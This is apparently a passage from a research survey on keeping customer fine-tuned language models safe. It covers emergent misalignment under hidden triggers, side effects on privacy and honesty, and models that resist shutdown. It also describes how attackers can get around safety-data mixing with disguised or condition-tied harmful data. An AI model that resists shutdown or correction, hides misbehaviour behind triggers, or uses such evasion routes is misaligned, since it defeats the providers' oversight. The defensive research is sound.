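A more serious concern is that mixing may hide the misbehavior from the test without removing it. The GPT-4o models that Dubiński and colleagues trained on insecure code and harmless chat passed the standard questions, even when 90 percent of the examples were insecure code, but misbehaved when a system prompt asked for a Python string. With that prompt, the models trained on 90 percent insecure code misbehaved 25.0 percent of the time, hardly more than those trained on 20 percent.

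The trigger can be a subject as well as a format. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal recipes without fish. The resulting GPT-4o model never gave a misaligned answer to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the trip was a fishing trip.

Harmless training after the customer's job also left some misalignment, though much less than mixing did. After 6,000 insecure coding examples followed by 10,000 harmless conversations, 0.41 percent of GPT-4o's answers under the Python prompt were misaligned, about ten times the rate without that prompt. A provider would still have to check how much of the customer's task the model retains after so much further training.

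Inoculation prompting can also leave a model misaligned under harmless system prompts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a system prompt that called it malicious and evil, and the model later gave misaligned answers even under a prompt that told it to seek the truth. Neither the original model nor one trained on secure code did this. Customers write their own system prompts, so a provider can't count on avoiding the ones that trigger misaligned answers. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that inoculation carried over less to related prompts when the training data also contained examples of the model reporting on itself.

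### Adding the customer's context to the safety data

*ContextLift* (Mai and Kaczér, 2026) found that ordinary mixed-in examples have the same weakness. Mai and Kaczér trained Qwen2.5-7B on the bad security, legal and medical advice, with one ordinary example for every five bad ones. They then asked the standard questions with and without an opening sentence about the customer's subject. For instance, a user might mention changing the office passwords before asking how to make money quickly.

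| Added data | Security advice | Legal advice | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% → 63.4% | 37.7% → 69.5% | 34.4% → 75.3% |
| Ordinary examples | 1.9% → 18.9% | 2.9% → 41.9% | 5.6% → 58.2% |
| ContextLift | 1.2% → 2.6% | 1.7% → 6.1% | 6.0% → 12.8% |

(Misaligned answers without and with the opening sentence.)

A provider that used ordinary examples and ran only the standard test would see a rate of 2.9 percent for legal advice and miss the 41.9 percent rate. Sentences about everyday subjects, such as sorting recipe cards, had a much smaller effect, so the effect must depend on the customer's subject.

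Mai and Kaczér's explanation resembles the earlier one for why generic refusals fail on multiple-choice questions. The mixed data mentions security only in examples with bad answers, so no example penalizes the model for misbehaving whenever security comes up.

The remedy is to give some safety examples the same context as the customer's data. ContextLift takes the opening sentences of a customer's request, up to the first one that asks for something, and attaches them to an unrelated safety example. For example, a user might complain about security alerts on a laptop, then ask for the capital of Peru and get the usual correct answer. These copies replace half of the ordinary examples, so the amount of training stays the same. A simple text-matching rule finds the opening sentences, and the provider doesn't need to know whether the customer's data is harmful.

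In further tests, copies without a new sentence didn't help. Copies with sentences from everyday conversations reduced the rates to 6.0, 15.3 and 22.3 percent, about three quarters of the full improvement. That version requires no access to the customer's text, so it could suit the hospitals and law firms that don't want their data reused. The full method carries the same privacy risk as rewritten examples, because it repeats the sentences most likely to contain personal details.

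ContextLift also worked when only a tenth of the customer's examples were harmful, as might happen with a careless customer. After an opening sentence on the customer's subject, 7.5 to 18.3 percent of answers were misaligned when ordinary examples were mixed in, compared with 2.0 to 4.1 percent with ContextLift. On four harmless tasks, accuracy with ContextLift was at most 1.3 points lower than with no added data.

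The evidence comes from one small model and one amount of added data. The comparison used a random sample of ordinary examples, so it is unclear whether examples chosen by the loss gap would also fail when users mention the customer's subject. ContextLift can find nothing to copy in data without introductory sentences, such as lists of contract clauses. It also doesn't address triggers in the output format or the system prompt unless the customer's prompts contain them.

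### What the provider should test

Because mixing confines misbehavior to the customer's subject, the misbehavior is most likely to appear in normal use. People who use a security company's chatbot, for example, mention security in almost every conversation. The standard questions don't mention it, so they test a situation that the chatbot will rarely encounter.

A provider can build a better test from the customer's own file. It can set aside some opening sentences, keep them out of the safety data, and put them before the standard questions. It should also ask the same questions after everyday sentences and run the whole test on the original model too. If the rate of misbehavior is much higher after the customer's sentences, the upload probably contains something harmful that the screen missed. Mai and Kaczér used 80 such prompts, with 10 answers to each. They estimate that the judge cost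 about $300 for all 454 computing jobs in their project. As in the refusal tests, the provider should use the customer's system prompt and output format and include some longer prompts.

Some of the remaining misbehavior will be the bad advice that the customer trained the model to give. Mai and Kaczér read the misaligned answers that remained with ContextLift and found that most responded to the opening sentence, for example by giving bad advice about a stomach pain the user had mentioned in passing. When users asked directly for medical advice, 98.6 percent of the answers were still misaligned, almost exactly the same share as without safety data. Mixing is designed to leave the customer's task intact, so it also preserves a harmful one. The provider also needs to test the model with questions from the customer's field and have someone who knows that field check the answers.

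## Whether honesty and deference survive along with refusals

Refusals in the safety data constrain how a model answers harmful requests, but providers also train models to behave well when there is nothing to refuse. A model should admit when it doesn't know whether a table is solid oak, and correct a user's false belief instead of agreeing to please them (sycophancy). It should leave private details out of messages that don't need them, follow the system prompt when a user's message conflicts with it, and accept correction or shutdown by the people responsible for it. If the safety data contains only refusals, the loss has no term for these behaviors. They survive only if the customer's data doesn't disturb them, or if protecting refusals happens to protect them too.

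### When good advice spreads to the wrong situation

The most direct test so far concerns privacy. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol write 1,000 questions and answers in which keeping or sharing data is the right thing to do. In one, a wildlife survey should keep its raw recordings because better software may later find faint calls in them. They then tested models tuned on this data on 1,000 questions where the same advice would be wrong, such as whether a smart-home service needs consent to keep background sounds from people's houses.

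Two more pairs of datasets followed the same design. Models trained on choosing farm animals by sex were tested with questions about equality between men and women. Models trained on factual descriptions of dangerous acts, such as animals jumping from cliffs, were tested with questions about human safety. A judge model removed the few training answers it classified as misaligned, so screening the upload would have found almost nothing. The table shows the percentage of misaligned test answers before and after training.

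| Test domain | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 1.0 → 11.9 | 0.2 → 15.3 | 2.4 → 31.2 | 2.2 → 28.2 |
| Gender equality | 0.6 → 34.4 | 1.6 → 29.2 | 3.0 → 43.6 | 3.4 → 51.1 |
| Physical safety | 6.9 → 18.3 | 6.3 → 17.0 | 25.8 → 31.4 | 20.9 → 27.2 |

The damage was mostly limited to the domain of the training data. After the privacy-related training, at most 0.8 percent of answers to the standard emergent misalignment questions were misaligned, so a provider that relied on those questions would not have noticed the damage.

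Bakman and colleagues then mixed 1,000 customer examples with 500 to 4,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF-QA, a public safety dataset, using only answers labeled safe. Safety data made up 33 to 80 percent of the mix, far more than a provider would normally use. All four models still often gave misaligned answers to privacy questions, and adding more safety data didn't consistently reduce them. The set by Bianchi and colleagues didn't solve the problem either. General safety data modestly improved results in a few other settings, such as the Qwen models on gender equality.

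Examples from the affected domain worked much better. Adding 50 privacy questions with good answers, less than 5 percent of the mix, returned the rate to that of the original models. Gender equality needed 25 examples, and physical safety needed 50 for Qwen models and 10 for Llama models. These results are probably somewhat optimistic, because the added examples and test questions came from the same generated set. A provider would also have to know in advance which domain to cover.

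The researchers also tried two remedies that don't change the training. Putting 2 to 32 good examples from the test domain in the prompt nearly eliminated the problem, except for Llama-3-8B on gender equality. A general instruction to pay attention to context lowered the privacy rate by at most 6 points and sometimes made the other two domains worse.

Bakman and colleagues trace the effect to similarities in how the model represents questions internally. In a simplified model with one layer, the layer multiplies a question's representation $h$ by the weights $W$. If training changes the weights by $\Delta W$, the output changes by

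$$h(W + \Delta W) - hW = h\,\Delta W$$

Questions with similar representations therefore undergo similar changes, even if they need different answers. In the original models, the test questions were almost as similar to the training questions as those were to one another, and training shifted both groups in similar directions. The original models began to give misaligned answers when the researchers applied the average shift to them directly. Reducing the similarity during training lowered the rate of misaligned answers in most settings. Shared vocabulary contributed to the effect, but rewording the test questions didn't eliminate it.

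This may also explain why general safety data failed. The control questions, from Dolly and XSTest, were much less similar to the training questions. If plain harmful requests are also very different from questions about storing data, a model can keep refusing them even after its advice about data has changed.

The researchers designed the test questions to mirror the training examples, so these rates don't show how often ordinary customer data would cause the problem. However, they found a weaker version of the problem in existing data. They selected 391 Dolly examples that ask the model to choose between options, such as which vehicles to avoid if you don't want a flat tire. Models trained on these gave more unfair answers than models trained on 391 random Dolly examples when asked parallel questions about people, such as which applicants to avoid hiring.

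### Losses that a refusal test misses

Harmless training can also damage honesty and privacy while leaving refusals intact. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained GPT-4o and four open models on 1,617 conversations whose answers they had rewritten to sound warmer while keeping the content. The models' error rates rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points on questions about medicine, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The increase was 11 points when users stated a wrong belief and 12.1 when they also expressed an emotion.

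The warm models refused AdvBench requests about as often as the originals. When two of the models were trained on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style, their error rates changed by anywhere from a 3-point rise to a 13-point drop, so the warmth caused the errors, not fine-tuning in general.

Ibrahim and colleagues didn't try mixing refusals into this job, but it probably wouldn't have helped. This is because the safety term has little effect while the model's refusals stay intact, even if the model has started to confirm many false beliefs.

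Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at protecting privacy. *Privacy Collapse* (Goel, Emde and colleagues, 2026) measured this with PrivacyLens, a set of 493 scenarios in which an AI agent with access to personal details must decide what to share. Training GPT-4o-mini on customer-support conversations lowered its accuracy by 17.1 percent, and training it on empathetic conversations lowered it by 24.3 percent. These are relative drops, so a fall from 80 to 60 percent would count as 25 percent. Training on math problems did no measurable harm. With the support and empathy data, scores on AgentHarm, a test of explicitly malicious tasks, changed by at most 2 percent. Fine-tuning on a furniture shop's support logs could therefore damage privacy without the provider's usual safety test detecting it.

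The researchers also wrote 3,000 office requests with two sets of answers. In one set, the assistant used any emails and files that seemed relevant, and in the other, it asked for permission first. Training on the first set lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 98.1 percent, while training on the second did almost no damage to any model. With an equal mix, the drop was still 65 percent.

This result looks worse for mixing than Bakman and colleagues' success with 50 privacy examples. But here the two halves gave conflicting answers to the same kinds of requests, and neither contained scenarios like those in the test. Removing the most damaging tenth of the customer's examples also helped, reducing GPT-4o-mini's drop from 24.3 to 14.9 percent with the empathetic conversations.

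### Replaying honesty data can teach the wrong lesson

In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was more likely to make up answers to unanswerable questions after they tuned it on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions. Simple classifiers could still identify the answerable questions from the model's activations, so the model had apparently kept this information but stopped expressing it. Sixty training steps on dedicated honesty data restored much of its lost tendency to admit ignorance.

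They then compared several repairs on five test sets, and the table gives the averages. F1 is high if the model declines most unanswerable questions and few others. The gap is how much more often it declines unanswerable questions than answerable ones.

| Repair | F1 | Gap, in points | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0 | 31.1 | 30.7% |
| Rehearsal | 63.7 | 5.7 | 29.2% |
| Dedicated honesty data | 70.6 | 33.4 | 27.1% |
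| Resetting selected neurons | 72.8 | 42.6 | 30.3% |

Rehearsal, another word for replay, improved F1 and almost closed the gap. A model that answered "I don't know" to every question would have an F1 of about 67 on a test with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. The rehearsal model scored within half a point of that on three of the five sets, so it seems to have learned to answer "I don't know" to nearly everything, which is the honesty equivalent of over-refusal. The last method, which Shi and colleagues developed, returns the neurons most important for honesty to their original weights and then makes a small correction. It did best, but Shi and colleagues ran the comparison themselves.

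### Following the right instructions

There is less evidence on instruction priority. Developers usually train models specifically to put system instructions above user messages, according to *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026). *IHEval* (2025), which tests models on conflicting instructions, found that explaining the order of priority in the prompt did not noticeably improve performance. In *Control Illusion* (2025), even LoRA training on simple conflicts improved a Llama model only inconsistently.

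These results suggest that the behavior is hard to teach, but they don't show how much of it a customer's fine-tuning job removes. No one seems to have published measurements of instruction priority before and after ordinary customer jobs, with or without safety mixing.

### Accepting correction and shutdown

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) separates obeying shutdown requests and not trying to prevent them from wider demands, such as repairing broken safety measures. It also limits the shutdown requirement to specified circumstances. That limit makes sense for a customer's model, since a shop's owner, but not a visitor to its website, should be able to switch off the shop's ordering agent.

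No published study appears to test whether mixing in safety data preserves deference. Results on refusals can't show this, because a model could refuse every request for malware and still argue against its own replacement.

The closest evidence comes from fine-tuning without safety data. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes how automated searches found ordinary-looking datasets that cause a chosen unwanted behavior. Each dataset has about 150 examples, and the searches used Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model. A study with human experts used 64 of the datasets, eight for each of eight behaviors. Only eight came from the search for shutdown resistance, but 67 percent of the 64, or about 43, made the model resist shutdown more often. At least 35 datasets therefore had this effect even though they came from searches for other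 behaviors.

The searches selected for side effects, so two thirds of customer datasets would not necessarily do the same. The increases were often modest, and some disappeared when the researchers trained the model again. Ye and colleagues also suspect a less alarming cause. The original model often answered questions about shutdown with disclaimers or stock refusals, and training may simply have made it more willing to discuss shutdown.

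If that is right, mixing in refusals could lower the measured rate of shutdown resistance by bringing back the stock replies. The model would look more deferential without being more willing to be shut down.

### Do these dispositions stand or fall together?

A narrow safety set may protect other dispositions too, because different dispositions may share internal features. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes persona vectors as gateway features, which affect a model's behavior in almost all contexts. On this account, training on insecure code shifts the model along an "evil" direction, and any example whose good answer depends on the same feature would help prevent that shift. A small number of ordinary examples restored good answers on many subjects in emergently misaligned models, which supports this argument.

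Other findings suggest that each disposition needs its own examples. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) cites evidence that sycophancy and truthfulness have independent directions in the activations, as do agreeing with users and flattering them. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), training on sycophantic data raised other measures of misalignment, including deception and harmful compliance, by less than 5 points. In *Tracking the Emergence and Evolution of Misaligned Traits throughout Model Training* (2026), Park, Chauhan and Liu trained a Qwen model on flawed math answers. Its score for making things up rose above 60 out of 100, while its malice score stayed near zero.

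Bakman and colleagues also found that the features behind context confusion in different domains were nearly perpendicular to one another. By contrast, earlier work on emergent misalignment had found similarities above 0.8 between features learned from different datasets.

Ye and colleagues recount that a dataset Anthropic used to teach Claude Opus 4.7 business skills made the model more dishonest. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.8* that honesty improved in the next version but resistance to prompt injection (instructions planted in text that the model reads) slipped somewhat, probably because Anthropic had removed training on such attacks. The same change apparently caused the improvement in honesty.

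I think the two arguments mostly apply to different customers. Harmful data can shift the model's broad persona, so good examples on almost any subject may help. Harmless data more often seems to change a particular habit, such as agreeing with sad users or using every available file. Most customers upload harmless data, so a provider shouldn't count on refusal examples to protect other behaviors, such as honesty and deference. Refusals may be a poor choice even against a shift in persona, since dropping them from the added examples improved the results on emergent misalignment.

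### What broader safety data would contain

A broader set would pair situations that look alike but need different answers. Otherwise the model could learn to contradict every user or withhold every personal detail. Here are three examples for the furniture shop:

| Disposition | Situation | Target answer | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | "I've had an awful week. Wood glue holds on painted shelves as well as on bare wood, right?" | Brief sympathy, then a clear no and advice to sand off the paint | The user says that paint weakens the bond, and the model agrees |
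| Privacy | The notes say that a buyer is recovering from surgery. The shop wants her delivery moved to Friday. | A message to the courier with the order number and new day, but no mention of surgery | The buyer asks the shop to tell the courier that she can't lift the parcel, and the message includes this |
| Accepting correction | "We're replacing you with a help page next month. Draft the plan." | A practical plan for the switch, with no argument for staying | The user asks what the page can't do, and the model says that it can't process refunds |

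The honesty example combines sadness with a false belief because warm models did especially badly on such messages. Its counterpart matters because agreement isn't always sycophantic. In the sycophancy data described in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), the user is right and the model honestly agrees in 29 percent of the non-sycophantic examples.

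To test honesty, the provider can ask the model new factual questions in which the user states no belief, a false belief or a true belief, and compare accuracy. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) reports that training on questions with and without the user's opinion, always with the correct answer as the target, reduced a small model's sycophancy score from 0.24 to 0.01 on 100 test questions. That training didn't have to compete with a customer's data. The provider should also include unanswerable questions and follow up when the model says it doesn't know. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) argues that this first reply shouldn't count as honest if the model then gives an answer.

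To test privacy, the provider can combine PrivacyLens with new scenarios from the customer's line of work. The provider should count both the private details the model reveals and the necessary ones it omits, since a message to a courier, for example, is useless if it leaves out what the courier needs.

Tests of deference need to distinguish resistance from useful advice. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) defines a good response to a planned shutdown as one in which the AI judges the decision on its merits, gives no weight to its own survival and offers to help with the transition. In a bad response, the AI raises practical-sounding objections, such as the loss of institutional memory, to avoid being shut down. Because a single answer may not show whether an objection is advice or resistance, the provider could describe the same replacement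 twice, once for the model and once for an ordinary booking program, and check whether the model objects more when it is the one being replaced.

A model that talks politely about being replaced might still keep working after someone tells it to stop. For agents, the provider should also interrupt a task with a legitimate stop request and see what the model does. *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes how to turn any record of an agent's actions into a shutdown test.

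The safety data also needs examples of instruction priority. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) had a language model rewrite half of the user prompts to conflict with the system prompt and kept the rest compatible. A provider could do the same with a customer's system prompts, so that the fine-tuned model has to recognize a conflict instead of learning to ignore users.

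These behaviors all have to share a limited number of safety examples. If safety data makes up 5 percent of the combined training data, a job with 10,000 customer examples includes 526 safety examples. An equal split gives about 88 each to refusals, harmless look-alikes, honesty, privacy, instruction priority and deference. Bakman and colleagues needed at most 50 examples for one domain, but their customer data had only 1,000 examples, so a larger job might need more.

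The provider could spend the budget better if it knew which behaviors a customer's data was likely to change. Frontier models may help predict this. In the study by Ye and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 86 percent of trials when asked to name a behavior that the dataset induced, compared with 63 percent for machine-learning researchers and 50 percent for random guesses. However, it named the behavior the search had targeted in only 57 percent of trials, and most of its other correct answers were shutdown resistance, which was common in that collection. A prediction could help the provider decide which examples to add, but the provider would still have to test the finished model for other behaviors.

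A first experiment on deference could run four fine-tuning jobs on the same customer data: one with no safety data, one with refusals, one with ordinary helpful examples and one with examples about correction and shutdown. The added sets should be the same size. The tests should include questions that the original model answers substantively, so that stock refusals don't count as success.

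## Attackers who expect the safety data

Unlike a customer who damages a model by accident, an attacker chooses data to get around the provider's safety examples. Someone who wants a model that helps with fraud can guess that the provider adds refusals to every job, prepare data to counteract them, and try again if the first attempt fails.

### What each side controls and knows

| | Customer | Provider |
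|---|---|---|
| Controls | The content and amount of data, the number of jobs, sometimes a few training settings | The safety data, the training objective, the screening, the final tests and the decision to release |
| Can observe | The finished model's answers and whether a job passed | The uploaded file, the weights and every request to the finished model |
| Usually doesn't know | The safety examples and test prompts | The customer's intentions and the conditions under which harmful behavior will appear |

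The provider sees the upload before training starts, so it can fit the defense to the data. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, 2026) studies defenses that give up this advantage and harden the model before any customer arrives, partly because privacy rules or contracts may keep a provider from inspecting every upload. The attacker has the advantage of being able to submit many jobs and needing only one to succeed.

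Attackers also differ in what they want. Li and colleagues distinguish a general loss of refusals from harmful behavior that appears only under a chosen condition, while the model otherwise seems normal. The second kind is much harder to detect with a standard test.

### What a low safety loss guarantees

Safety mixing keeps the loss low on the safety data. To see how little this guarantees elsewhere, treat refusing as a single outcome and let $\varepsilon$ be the average of $-\log p(\text{refusal})$ over the safety requests. If requests of some kind $R$ make up a fraction $q(R)$ of the safety data, then

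$$\text{average loss on } R \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{q(R)}$$

because no example can have a negative loss. An average loss of $\ell$ means an average refusal rate of at least $e^{-\ell}$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the guarantees are:

| Share of the safety data | Highest possible average loss | Lowest possible refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.01 | 99% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1% | 1 | 37% |
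| 0.1% | 10 | Close to 0% |
| 0% | No limit | 0% |

A model that refuses a thousand varied requests normally refuses many others too, and ordinary customer data isn't especially likely to change that. But an attacker looks for data that leaves the model refusing every request in the safety data while still fulfilling kinds of requests that the safety data omits.

*Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) proves that a limit on the average increase in safety loss allows large increases on some examples, so a model can fail even on requests in the safety data. Suppose the provider limits the average increase to 0.05 nats. If the loss rose by 1.2 nats on 4 percent of the requests and stayed the same on the rest, the average increase would be only 0.048 nats, but the probability of a refusal on the affected requests would fall from 95 to about 29 percent.

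They propose limiting the fraction of safety examples that get much worse. If $\Delta_i$ is the rise in loss on example $i$, at most a fraction $\alpha$ may have $\Delta_i > \tau$. A yes-or-no count has no useful gradient, so they replace it with a ramp that is never smaller than the count:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\bigl(0,\; 1+\beta(\Delta_i-\tau)\bigr)\;\le\;\alpha$$

At each step, the training code changes the customer's update only as much as needed to meet this condition, which is similar to gradient projection. Computing the extra gradient roughly doubles the time per step.

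In the main experiments, $\tau = 0.1$, $\beta = 10$ and $\alpha = 0.05$. With these values, the ramp simplifies to $\max(0, 10\Delta_i)$, so the condition limits the average rise to 0.005 nats, counting examples that improve as zero. The method as tested therefore still limits an average, but strictly enough that at most 5 percent of the examples can rise by more than 0.1 nats. The limit does not cover requests outside the safety data.

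### Outweighing the safety data

The simplest way for a customer to defeat mixing is to supply enough harmful data to overwhelm the refusal examples. Researchers usually test this by raising the harmful fraction of an otherwise ordinary dataset. The next table combines results from Hu and colleagues, who used SST2, and Nguyen and colleagues, who used GSM8K. Both groups tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples, and the columns give the harmful fraction.

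| Task and method | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, no defense | 1.3% | 21.9% | 33.7% | 61.7% |
| SST2, Lisa | 0.9% | 14.5% | 23.7% | 39.1% |
| SST2, learned weights | 1.1% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| GSM8K, no defense | 2.1% | 10.7% | 15.6% | 23.9% |
| GSM8K, Lisa | 1.0% | 3.1% | 3.8% | 5.9% |
| GSM8K, Antibody | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.0% | 1.2% |

(Harmful answers to BeaverTails requests.)

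Lisa, which alternates between safety and customer data, slows the rise without stopping it. The two methods with flat results reduce the influence of customer examples that look harmful. Antibody does this by comparing the probability of the customer's answer $y_i$ to request $x_i$ with that of a stock refusal $y_r$:

$$r_i = \log\frac{p(y_i \mid x_i)}{p(y_r \mid x_i)}, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/T}}$$

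The weight $w_i$ multiplies the example's loss, and the temperature $T$ controls how sharply the weights differ. Suppose a batch has three harmless examples with $r = 2$ and a harmful one with $r = -3$. With $T = 1$, the harmful example's weight is about 0.002, compared with 0.25 in an ordinary average. Adding harmful examples then has little effect, as long as the model still tends to refuse them.

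Antibody also trains the model before the customer's job so that harmful examples produce small gradients. With 20 percent harmful data, this step alone lowered the rate on GSM8K from 23.9 to 13.0 percent. Adding the weights lowered it to 4.4 percent, and training the model to refuse after a simulated attack lowered it to 1.2 percent.

Hu and colleagues instead learn the weights during training. The model trains on the safety data and the weighted customer data together. A customer example loses weight if its loss is above the weighted average and gains weight if its loss is below it. The rate of harmful answers stayed at or below 1.8 percent even when all the customer data was harmful. The weights can't explain all of that result, since with no harmless examples they can only shift influence from some harmful examples to others. The job also included 1,000 safety examples, as many as the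 customer supplied, and these probably explain much of the result. Honest customers' unusual but harmless examples may also have a high loss and lose weight.

The amount of harmful data matters as well as its fraction. Hu and colleagues tested Booster, which trains the model before release to resist simulated harmful updates. When they held the harmful fraction at 10 percent, the model's rate of harmful answers rose from 3.8 percent with 500 customer examples to 33.6 percent with 2,000. A provider that tests only small jobs could badly overestimate how well such a defense works.

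#### Newer models and larger fractions

Entesari and Fazlyab tested harmful fractions up to 50 percent on newer models, with three runs for each result. They first trained each model on 5,000 BeaverTails answers labeled safe and then ran the customer's job for 20 epochs. These are the rates of harmful answers for Qwen-3.5-4B tuned on SST2:

| Method | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 42.5% | 43.7% | 51.6% | 54.6% |
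| Lisa | 39.5% | 42.1% | 44.7% | 48.9% |
| SafeGrad | 37.7% | 39.3% | 41.5% | 44.5% |
| Safe LoRA | 35.1% | 36.1% | 36.4% | 36.3% |
| The new constraint | 31.1% | 32.5% | 33.9% | 34.0% |

Before the customer's job, the rate was 35.0 percent. In the study that introduced SafeGrad, its harmful rate hardly changed with the harmful fraction, but here it rose by almost 7 points. This is a good reason to doubt that a method's harmful rate stays steady when only its inventors have measured it, as is the case for the method in the last row.

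"No worse than before" is also a low standard here, because the starting models already gave harmful answers often. The researchers' own safety training had raised Llama-3.1-8B's rate of harmful answers from 55.3 to 78.6 percent, and Qwen-3.5-9B's from 43.4 to 54.6 percent. BeaverTails had already proved to be poor safety data in experiments by Fang and colleagues.

Strong protection can also remove most of the customer's benefit from fine-tuning. When half the data was harmful and the task was GSM8K, Qwen-3.5-4B reached 63.3 percent math accuracy without a defense, 54.2 percent with SafeGrad, and only 26.7 percent with the new constraint. The model gave harmful answers 49.5 percent of the time with SafeGrad and 36.0 percent with the constraint. Few honest customers upload data that is half harmful, so the loss of accuracy matters mainly if it also occurs on clean data.

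In *Learning to Stay Safe*, Goel and colleagues added harmful examples to Alpaca in varying proportions. Their method, which strengthens the KL penalty when the data looks risky, kept harmful compliance between 1 and 9 percent for every model and proportion.

These results suggest that a provider can limit the effect of volume, at least for harmful data that resembles its safety data. Hu, Nguyen, Entesari and their respective coauthors all drew the safety examples, the harmful customer examples and the main test requests from versions of BeaverTails. Huang and colleagues point out that a defense is meaningless if the defender already knows the attack data. Using separate examples from one collection avoids exact overlap but barely tests the coverage limit.

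### Behavior tied to conditions the safety data doesn't cover

An attacker doesn't need a large volume of harmful data if the harmful behavior appears only under a condition that never occurs in the safety data. The loss on the safety examples then stays low throughout training, so neither mixing nor projection corrects much.

The clearest evidence comes from experiments on emergent misalignment by Dubiński and colleagues, in which models trained on data with only 5 percent insecure code still gave misaligned answers when a prompt asked for a Python string. The effect was larger in GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4o. For every mix with up to 90 percent insecure code, at most 2.1 percent of GPT-4.1's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. With the Python prompt, the rate was 31.2 percent when 20 percent of the data was insecure code and 43.3 percent when 90 percent was. The researchers saw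 the same pattern in DeepSeek-V3.1, including when they used bad security advice instead of code.

On some questions, misalignment peaked at an intermediate fraction of harmful data and then fell as the fraction increased. The pattern held in repeated runs, so it wasn't noise. A provider that tests only clean and mostly harmful datasets could therefore miss the worst case.

A stated reason for harmful content can also become a condition for misaligned behavior. Training on insecure code that users requested for a class had seemed harmless. But Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 trained on this code gave misaligned answers 7.1 percent of the time when the test questions had a similar classroom framing, and almost never without it. A phishing-awareness company's upload could cause the same problem, since its requests also give a good reason for producing harmful text.

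A provider can defend against this failure by giving the safety examples the customer's own conditions, as rewriting and ContextLift do. This is easier because the condition usually has to appear in the uploaded file. But copying it from the file may not be enough, since some of Dubiński and colleagues' models, trained under one system prompt, also misbehaved under prompts with the opposite meaning. Conditions can also be subjects or languages, as Li and colleagues note, so a search for suspicious words would miss many of them.

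Li and colleagues report that harmful behavior learned in one language did not carry over to others in models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, although earlier work had found nearly perfect transfer in larger models. Finding no harmful behavior in a small model is therefore weak evidence that a commercial model has none.

### Harmful data that doesn't look harmful

Some data teaches harmful behavior through examples that each seem innocent. In an experiment that Dubiński and colleagues repeated, 90 individually harmless answers among about 3,000 ordinary ones gave GPT-4.1 a harmful persona that appeared only under a particular condition. Hu and colleagues also cite attacks designed to pass moderation.

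Screening is weakest here because it has nothing obvious to flag. The weights in Antibody may fail for the same reason. If the model doesn't recognize an example as something to refuse, it gives the customer's answer a higher probability than the refusal, and the example keeps its full weight. The harmful example that had a weight of 0.002 in the batch above would have a weight of 0.25 if its score were 2 instead of −3.

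Nguyen and colleagues' results on AlpacaEval, a set of varied open-ended instructions, may be an early sign of this. When 20 percent of the data was harmful, 24.2 percent of the Antibody model's answers were harmful, compared with 11.4 percent for Lisa, although Antibody was much safer on the three narrower tasks. Open-ended answers probably resemble harmful answers more than sentiment labels do, which would make them harder to separate from harmful ones. The comparison comes from a single run, and the harmful examples weren't disguised.

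One advantage of safety mixing here is that it responds to changes in the model's behavior, so it doesn't have to identify the harmful examples. This may be why mixing in refusals reduced the harm from the obedient persona, which the moderation tools had not flagged. But mixing offers little protection if the disguise also keeps the new behavior from appearing on the safety requests, so the provider still needs to test the model's behavior under other conditions.

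### Fixed and adaptive attackers

In a fixed attack, researchers choose the data without considering the defense. In an adaptive attack, they know how the defense works and change the attack to get around it. Only adaptive attacks support a claim about determined attackers, because a real attacker won't keep using data that fails.

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tests a defense that trains the model against simulated attacks. Its adaptive tests change the training settings, the loss and the order of harmless and harmful data. Some of these changes require control of the training code, which customers of a closed service don't have. The order of the data is more relevant, because customers can effectively choose it if the service lets them fine-tune an already tuned model.

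| Experiments | What the attack varied | Adaptive? |
|---|---|---|
| Entesari and Fazlyab | Harmful fraction, task, model | No |
| Hu and colleagues | Harmful fraction, amount and source of data, obedient persona | No |
| Nguyen and colleagues, main experiments | Harmful fraction, task, epochs, learning rate | No |
| Goel and colleagues, mixed-data test | Harmful fraction, model | No |
| Akram and colleagues | Little, since the study varied the defense | No |
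| *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* | Training settings, loss, order of data | Yes |

(The title by Hu and colleagues begins "Adaptive Defense", but there the word describes a defense that adjusts to each dataset.)

The fixed tests are still useful for comparing methods and estimating the harm from careless customers. But none of the experiments in the table tests an attacker who fully knows a safety-mixing scheme and chooses new data in response. The closest evidence is indirect and comes from two defenses that worked against one version of an attack but failed against another. Eiras and colleagues defeated generic safety data by changing the format of the customer's task, and Peng and colleagues found a way past the constraint on the first five tokens.

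### Secrecy and variation

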